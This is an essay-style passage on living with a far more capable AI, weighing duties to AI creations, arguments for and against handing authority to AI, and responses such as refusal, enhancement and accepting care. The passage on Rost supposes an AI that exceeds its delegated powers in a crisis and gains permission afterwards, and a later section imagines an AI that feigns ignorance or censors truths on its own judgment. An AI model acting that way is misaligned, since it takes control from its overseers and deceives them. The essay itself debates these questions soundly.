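People may have duties to what they create even if they don't have to let it take their place. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein abandons his creature on the night it comes to life. The creature later tells him that it will do its duty to humanity if he does his duty to it. Victor agrees to make it a companion, but destroys her before she is finished because he fears the pair would have children. On his deathbed he admits that he had a duty to make the creature as happy as he could, but says he had a greater duty to his own species.

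Victor is a poor judge of his own conduct, but both duties are plausible. Someone who creates a being that can suffer owes it care. Grown children are entitled to live their own lives but not to govern their parents. If an AI had interests, people might owe it decent treatment and a good deal of freedom without owing it authority over them.

This reply leaves a difficulty, because people who kept an off switch for such a being would have the same unchecked power over it that they feared it would have over them. Chin and colleagues report that the philosopher Sven Nyholm compares control over others to slavery and concludes that some kinds of control over AI may not be good. The difficulty disappears if an AI has no interests, but if it does have them, the people who most want to keep control have the strongest reason not to build it.

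### The case for handing over

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed that it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Petrov was right to doubt the machine, but it does not reflect well on human government that so much depended on one officer's guess.

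A small yearly risk of catastrophe becomes a large one if it lasts long enough. If the chance of a nuclear war were, for illustration, 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. People have also committed genocides and let children die of diseases they knew how to prevent. If a friendly AI could stop all this, a great many people would die because humans stayed in charge, most of them without any say in the decision. Anyone who would still refuse to hand over authority has to explain why political freedom matters more than those people's survival.

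Those who want people to stay in charge can point to human successes, such as the United States and the Soviet Union working together during the Cold War to eradicate smallpox. But a superintelligence could presumably have done it sooner. A better argument is that the risk of catastrophe supports delegating only the tasks that would prevent one. An AI might need power over missiles to prevent a nuclear war, but it would not need power over schools or marriage.

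However, Rost describes three ways an AI's limited powers could spread. Legislators impressed by its work on missiles might vote to give it authority over pandemics and then banking. In a crisis, it might exceed its powers, succeed, and receive permission afterwards. Its powers might also spread because problems overlap, since a weapons treaty affects trade and trade affects food. Rost recalls that the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator during a military crisis in 458 BC, and that he resigned after sixteen days. Cincinnatus lived among people who expected him to go home and could make trouble for him if he didn't.

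The case for permanent surrender also depends on people taking their authority back when they shouldn't. This is possible, and Luck's story of a decadent humanity bent on conquest shows how terrible it could be. But people who delegate powers for a limited time can renew them whenever the AI has done well, while people who surrender their authority permanently can do nothing if they have misjudged the AI. Nobody should give up the chance to correct a mistake unless they are far more confident in the AI than in everyone who will ever live under it.

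### The statements of 30 November 2026

Two prominent statements on the same day opposed handing control to AI. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight and independent checks.

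Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The Next Web reports that they proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise those limits over time. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before going past each limit.

Altman and Brockman's position has a serious drawback, because if people never build a superintelligence, they lose any cures it might have found. The position is notable because their company stands to profit from building one, although a public statement doesn't bind the company. Both statements leave plenty of room for delegation, and neither presents succession as desirable.

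Limiting what AI can do would not be enough to keep people in control. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence without a sudden leap in AI's abilities, and Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control to systems far below superintelligence. The freight company lost its ability to plan routes because its rivals dismissed their managers and the colleges stopped training new ones. To keep the control that Burnham wants, governments might have to pay people to stay good at work that machines already do better.

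## Ways of living with a far more capable system

One response to a far more capable system is to pay people to stay good at work that machines do better. People have proposed many others, from refusing to use the system to accepting its care, and some people have begun to act on them. To judge a response, we can ask what it would preserve, what people would have to give up, and whether one person could adopt it alone. Some responses work only if other people join in or the AI permits them.

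### Refusing to use AI

On the day OpenAI announced Astra's ten results, Tasmin Chu, a 24-year-old doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, wrote that the news had ruined her morning. Her essay *Mathematicians need to act* asks colleagues not to work for AI companies, check proofs for them or accept their gifts. She also wanted them to stop asking language models to prove new theorems until the profession had firmer rules. At the time, she saw nothing wrong with a field voting to let AI work on a conjecture it had failed to settle for 80 years. By August, in *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, she had decided that even this would be unethical.

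*The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) calls for "total opposition" to AI in mathematics. Weinreich thinks mathematicians value the practice of proving more than the theorems, much as an athlete's job is to play well, and that writing out a proof is an irreplaceable step in understanding it. About 150 mathematicians emailed in response. Their emails led to the Association for Human Mathematics, which had about 700 members by late September.

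Many of these objections concern the companies, which both writers accuse of endangering everyone. Those would not apply to a friendly AI whose benefits everyone shared. Two others would: that people understand less mathematics when they stop producing it, and that many would not enter a field they could add nothing to.

Mathematicians who refused AI would preserve the practice of proving things, but they would give up some of the understanding that proofs are supposed to provide. Chu concedes that mathematics would progress more slowly without AI, and calls this by far the strongest objection to her view. She also agrees with a friend, Marcel Goh, that a doctor would be wrong to refuse an AI that helped diagnose twice as many patients and do so more accurately. Refusal is therefore easiest to defend in subjects like pure mathematics, where hardly anyone outside the field suffers if a result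 comes late.

Refusing to use AI is also very hard to do alone. Chu estimates that another mathematician who heard her idea for a current project would need three to six months to write it up, while a leading model could do it for about $200. Anyone who refuses risks losing the result to someone who uses AI. Noahpinion considers collective refusal extremely unlikely and predicts that it would fail, and Chu herself doesn't expect to win. Even a united profession might have little power. In the summer she argued that AI companies needed mathematicians to check their proofs, but in November the Riemann proof arrived in a form a computer could check.

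### Reserving some activities for people

A more modest response is to keep AI out of particular activities. Weinreich wants mathematics departments to reserve some posts for people who avoid AI and to give AI-free papers more weight in promotions. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) agrees with Chu that mathematicians' power lies in their control of refereeing, hiring and journals, but disagrees with her refusal to negotiate with the companies.

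A single department could reserve posts for people who work without AI even if no others did, just as a single chess tournament can ban engines. The rule would be harder to enforce than in chess, where officials can search players for phones, because nobody can supervise six months of thinking at home.

Another of Weinreich's proposals avoids this difficulty. People could claim co-ownership of a proof, even after publication, by showing that they understand it as well as we now expect its author to. Examiners would have to test only what claimants understood, not how they came to understand it. The tests would be slow, since explaining one paper in full can take a graduate course, but people who no longer wrote papers would have the time.

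Reserving activities for humans across a whole society takes more organisation than doing so as an individual. Scientific American notes a similar difference among the recommendations of the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI in mathematics. Individuals and companies can disclose their use of AI whenever they like, but regulating the industry requires governments or large-scale organisation.

Many Americans already want to reserve some matters for humans. In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked US adults what role AI should play in various activities, with about 2,500 answering each question (*American Trends Panel W173*, 2025). Some 73% said AI should play no role at all in advising people about their faith in God, 66% said the same about judging whether two people could fall in love, and 60% about deciding how to govern the country. Only 18% wanted to keep AI out of developing new medicines.

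These preferences mostly follow the sensible principle of accepting AI's help where lives depend on the result and keeping it out where the point is for people to do something themselves. Government is the difficult case because people have a strong interest in governing themselves, but bad government also causes deaths. Some respondents may simply have distrusted the AI of 2025. If nobody could overrule a superintelligence, whatever a society reserved for people would stay reserved only as long as the superintelligence respected that choice.

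### Interpreting what machines find

People who can no longer make discoveries might still study those made by machines. The mathematician writing in Nautilus reports that many colleagues want doctoral students to digest and explain proofs as well as solve problems. Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, imagines a more complete division of labour, in which papers would exist mainly to help people understand mathematics and a "Mathematical Universal Machine" would measure the subject's progress.

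The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined life alongside far more capable minds in a one-page story in *Nature*, later reprinted as "The Evolution of Human Science". The story takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. Genetically altered "metahumans" now do all the important science, and share their findings by a kind of direct transfer that ordinary brains cannot receive. Human scientists decipher clumsy translations of the results and take metahuman devices apart to see how they work. Some study a particle collider under the Gobi Desert from a distance, using a neutrino detector that they also don't understand.

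Critics in the story compare interpreting metahuman research to Native Americans studying how to smelt bronze when European steel tools were easy to get. The editorial replies that people are not competing with metahumans, and that interpretation adds to human knowledge just as original research did. Human scientists might also notice uses that metahumans missed, because metahumans are largely unaware of human concerns.

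A friendly superintelligence would know about human concerns and would probably explain its results far better than Chiang's metahumans do. This would help anyone who wanted to understand the results but hurt professional interpreters. *Math after AI* (2026) warns that anyone who hopes AI is inherently incapable of writing exposition will be disappointed. Weinreich points out that when Tao published an explanation of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, he disclosed that the explanation reported AI-generated thoughts. Weinreich compares an interpreter in this position to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to win one game or draw both, but only by relaying the grandmasters' moves.

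The comparison is fair to someone who passes on an explanation without following it, but not to someone who has understood it. Chu accepts that human digestion of proofs is, by definition, the one kind of work AI cannot do for people, but she objects that people would do it badly. She compares mathematics to a living language, which people learn because they expect to speak it. If machines wrote all the proofs, mathematics would become like Latin, and people don't learn dead languages very well.

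This is a good reason not to spend all one's time reading. But people could keep speaking the language by proving known theorems themselves. Chu's first essay says that most people with mathematics degrees never prove an original result, and rederiving old ones is still important for them.

People who interpreted an AI's discoveries would still understand them, but would lose the chance to make them first. They could do this as a pastime if the AI shared its results, but making a career of it would also require someone to pay them. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026) mocks the idea that society should divide its spending on mathematics among people, computer models and planks of wood according to how much truth each produces. It argues that people need the practice of mathematics, not only the technology that comes from it. Taxpayers who agreed could fund interpreters as they fund orchestras.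 Chu's own argument for public funding is that mathematicians teach students and explain their subject to the public, but this argument would be weaker if an AI taught better.

### Enhancing people

If people can't follow what a superintelligence does, they might try to enhance themselves until they can. Drugs, gene therapy or a connection between brain and machine might help. Enhancement is the only response that might narrow the gap in ability, so it could in principle let people make original discoveries again and make them harder to dominate.

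In Chiang's story, the treatment works only on an embryo whose brain has not begun to form, so it can't help the people who feel left behind. Parents who choose it must either let their child join metahuman culture and become incomprehensible to them, or keep the child away from that culture, which is severe deprivation for a metahuman. Hardly any parents still choose the treatment.

Adults might prefer a gradual upgrade, which Chiang's narrator hopes for. But the person who benefits might no longer be the person who was worried. Suppose a woman of forty loves her husband, her choir and number theory. By sixty, after many upgrades, she reads the superintelligence's proofs as easily as a newspaper, but her husband bores her and she can't bear human music. She remembers being afraid of falling behind and is glad she didn't, but it is hard to say that the woman of forty got what she wanted.

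People can change greatly without this kind of loss. A nine-year-old who grows up to be a physicist stops caring about most of what she loved at nine, and nobody thinks the child has lost her life. But the child had few settled commitments and expected to grow up. The woman of forty wanted to understand more as part of the life she already had, and the upgrades ended much of that life. She would have less to fear from an enhancement that preserved her attachments. This may be possible, since parents love toddlers whose conversation is far simpler than their own.

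Enhancement would also put pressure on people who didn't want it, because if they refused they would fall behind their neighbours as well as the AI. People who chose it might never be able to stop upgrading, since the AI could keep improving. They would also probably need the AI to design the upgrades, so they would depend on it to decide what sort of minds they should have.

### Accepting care

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak once feared that computers would replace people. By 2015 he had changed his mind, and he told a technology conference in Austin that people would want to be the family pet and always be looked after. He said he had started feeding his dog steak because he wanted to treat others as he would like to be treated.

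One reader of Lederman's essay recommended similar humility. He expected people to be to AI what monkeys are now to people, and thought this need not be devastating, because new species have always replaced the dominant ones. The comparison is worrying because people have cut down many of the monkeys' forests, but a friendly AI would presumably treat people better.

Accepting care would preserve health, comfort, friendship and any curiosity that people still had. It requires no effort and no agreement with anyone else. But people would give up the freedom that Sparrow and Pettit care about, and they would depend on the AI more completely than under any other response. Accepting care would also be harder for people than for dogs, because people would know that they had once been in charge, whereas dogs, as far as anyone can tell, have no opinion about who should be.

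People can accept care without accepting the position of a pet. A hospital patient lets others feed her, wash her and decide what drugs she should have, but she can refuse an operation or go home. Americans seem to want something like this from AI. Pew Research Center found that 73% would let it help with their daily tasks at least a little, but only 13% thought they would ever trust it to make important decisions for them. 54% thought they never would, down from 63% a year earlier, mostly because more people were unsure.

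### Relationships, worship and contemplation

People who never based their worth on their abilities would have less to lose. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter of Catholic teaching on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the Vatican's office for doctrine, said the Pope insists in it that humanity must not lose sight of its own dignity. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) also reports the remark that Christianity's most original contribution is its conviction that human beings "always transcend the sum of their achievements". On this view, people find fulfilment in relationships and in giving themselves to others.

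If that is right, a superintelligence could outdo people at everything without making them worth any less, and the last step of the argument from purpose would fail. There is also a secular version of this view. Lederman says one reader of his essay thought him a bit of an alien for not seeing that caring relationships with family and friends are the only real source of meaning.

A life devoted to others still depends on having friends who have not come to prefer machines. Worship and contemplation depend less on other people, and a friendly AI would have no reason to prevent them. But a person who starts praying in order to have a purpose probably won't find one without coming to believe that someone is listening.

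Contemplation requires less belief. Another reader of Lederman's essay quoted Oscar Wilde, who hoped that machines would do all the unpleasant work while people made beautiful things, read them, or simply looked at the world with delight. Lederman mostly agreed with Wilde, but doubted that he had fully appreciated what it would be like if machines also made better art than people. That would matter less to someone who was content to look at the world than to someone who hoped to add something beautiful to it.

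Philosophy might survive as a form of contemplation, if its point is constant self-examination. Lederman doesn't share this view, because he thinks philosophy aims at truth as much as physics does. But he thinks that even if a machine found all the new arguments, people would still have to weigh them and make up their own minds.

### An AI that holds back

A well-disposed AI could leave people some discoveries by not telling them everything it knew, as good teachers already do. Chu describes how mathematicians train doctoral students by giving them manageable problems, such as extending a known proof to a slightly more general case. The supervisor could often solve the problem faster, but the student learns the techniques of the field by solving it herself. The experiment in which clues about Mars helped children learn to ask better questions suggests that machines can teach this way too.

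The mentor's method preserves learning and the pleasure of finding things out. But it delays answers, so it would be indefensible when the answer is a cure. An AI using this method would also have to be honest about what it was doing. If it pretended not to know an answer, it would be deceiving people for their own good, and they could no longer rely on it when it said it didn't know.

Whether one person could choose this arrangement alone depends on what she wants from it. If she wants to learn, she can ask the AI for only hints, and it doesn't matter if her neighbour asks for the full proof. If she wants to be the first to find the proof, the AI has to withhold it from everyone. Any other superintelligence would have to do the same, since one that answered freely would end the search.

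Students also have a kind of independence that humanity might lack. They choose to study, they can look things up in a library, and many eventually know more than their supervisors. An AI that decided by itself which truths people were ready for would be more like a censor than a mentor, however good its reasons. People could avoid that by deciding what it should withhold and keeping the right to change their minds.

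### Grieving for a way of life

Lederman dreads a post-instrumental world even though he thinks it could be far better than ours overall. He compares the loss he fears with other losses, and finds the slow death of the dialects around Sellero the closest match.

Behind the village, every hundred yards of the path to the summer pastures has its own name. In nearby Paspardo, a street with chestnut trees is called "bread street" because chestnuts were once such an important food. Young people no longer speak the dialect. They drive to the pastures too fast to name the places on the way, and some buy their chestnuts in a shop. Lederman thinks it reasonable to mourn these losses while agreeing that life in the valley has improved.

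He is right that people can consistently judge the new life better and still grieve for what they lost. The judgment compares two whole ways of living, but people grieve for particular things, and a greater good elsewhere does not bring those back. A widow can mourn her first husband without being wrong that she is happier in her second marriage.

Lederman told a reader that he also had the larger aim of showing that many people's hostility to this utopia is personal grief, not a well-founded belief that it would be worse. The dialects do not establish that. Knowing where a belief came from does not tell us whether it is false, and a pessimist with an argument, such as Marx's, is entitled to a reply to it. Lederman replies that other goods would make up for the loss of needed work, but whether this reply succeeds does not depend on whether the pessimist is grieving.

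The old people of Sellero have lived both ways and do not want to go back, whereas nobody can yet speak from experience about a post-instrumental world. In Sellero, their neighbours' children often left for better lives one family at a time, while others stayed. But everyone might have to enter a post-instrumental world together, within a few years, without having met anyone who had lived in one.

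Grieving does not require other people's cooperation or the AI's permission, and it preserves a true memory of what was good about the old life. It can also prevent a bad decision, because someone who recognises her dread as grief does not have to oppose a cure to stay loyal to the work it would end. But grief doesn't give her anything to do afterwards, and Lederman doesn't claim it consoles him. He expects his fear to stay, and says he has learned to relish the twilight.

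### What people expect AI to do to them

The same Pew survey asked a representative sample of 5,023 American adults how the increased use of AI "will impact people's ability to do each of the following". The margin of error was 1.6 percentage points.

| Ability | Better | Worse | Neither | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think creatively | 16% | 53% | 16% | 16% |
| Form meaningful relationships | 5% | 50% | 25% | 20% |
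| Make difficult decisions | 19% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Solve problems | 29% | 38% | 15% | 17% |

The result for relationships is the most worrying because so many of the hopeful responses depend on them. Half of those surveyed were also extremely or very concerned that people would get worse at doing things on their own. Pew Research Center asked 1,515 people who rated AI's risks as high to explain why in their own words. Of these, 27% mentioned the erosion of human abilities and connections, while only 9% mentioned job losses.

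Some people also cared whether a work of art was made by a human or an AI. Asked to imagine that a painting they really liked turned out to be by AI, 49% said they would like it less and 48% said their view wouldn't change. For a song, 38% said they would like it less and 58% said it would make no difference. If people behave as they predict, human artists could keep part of their audience.

None of these questions is about purpose or meaning in life. A person might expect AI to make people less creative without expecting them to find life empty, or the reverse. The respondents were also predicting the effects of increased use of AI, not of living with a superintelligence.

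### Whether the loss belongs to one generation

Lederman suspects that he and Lee Sedol are "out of date models", trained to prize achievements that later generations will value differently. Many professional Americans, he says, see work as part of who they are, as other people see the mountains they grew up among. He says his children's generation will know how to live without work. Chu likewise says that mathematicians' culture has conditioned them to believe they add value by proving theorems.

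Chess supports this view, since players who grew up long after Deep Blue still devote themselves to the game. The survey gives some reason for doubt. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 61% of adults under 30 expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with about four in ten of those aged 65 and over. The age gap was similar for expectations about relationships. Young people had heard more about AI and used it more than older people, so they may have been better informed, or just more exposed to bad news about it. Either way, they did not expect a world in which they would feel at home.

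Chu is also in her twenties, and says the doctoral students her age that she talks to overwhelmingly plan to leave mathematics if working conditions deteriorate. This is weaker evidence against Lederman than it seems, because training matters more than age here, and she had spent seven years in a profession that rewards discovery. Today's young adults also went to school before AI could do their homework.

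A better test would be to study children who grow up with a superior AI and never receive praise for being first. If they still get discouraged when they learn that a machine has already answered their questions, the desire to discover things is not merely a product of Lederman's upbringing. Small children push a parent's hands away so they can put on their own shoes, and they seem to want to do things themselves long before anyone teaches them to admire explorers. But they don't mind that the parent can already tie a lace, so they show a desire for competence, which could survive under a superintelligence, and not a desire to be first.

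Even if the next generation felt no grief, it might have lost something. Lederman recalls the end of Edith Wharton's *The Age of Innocence*, in which the ageing Newland Archer wonders whether his son's generation, so sure of getting what it wants, can love as he did. The son would be a poor judge of that because he has never felt what his father felt, and Archer is not impartial because he built his life around giving up the woman he loved.

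Growing up with an AI would do even less to answer the argument from power. If Pettit is right, people raised under an unchecked superintelligence would be no freer than those who remembered life before it, although they would probably object to it less.
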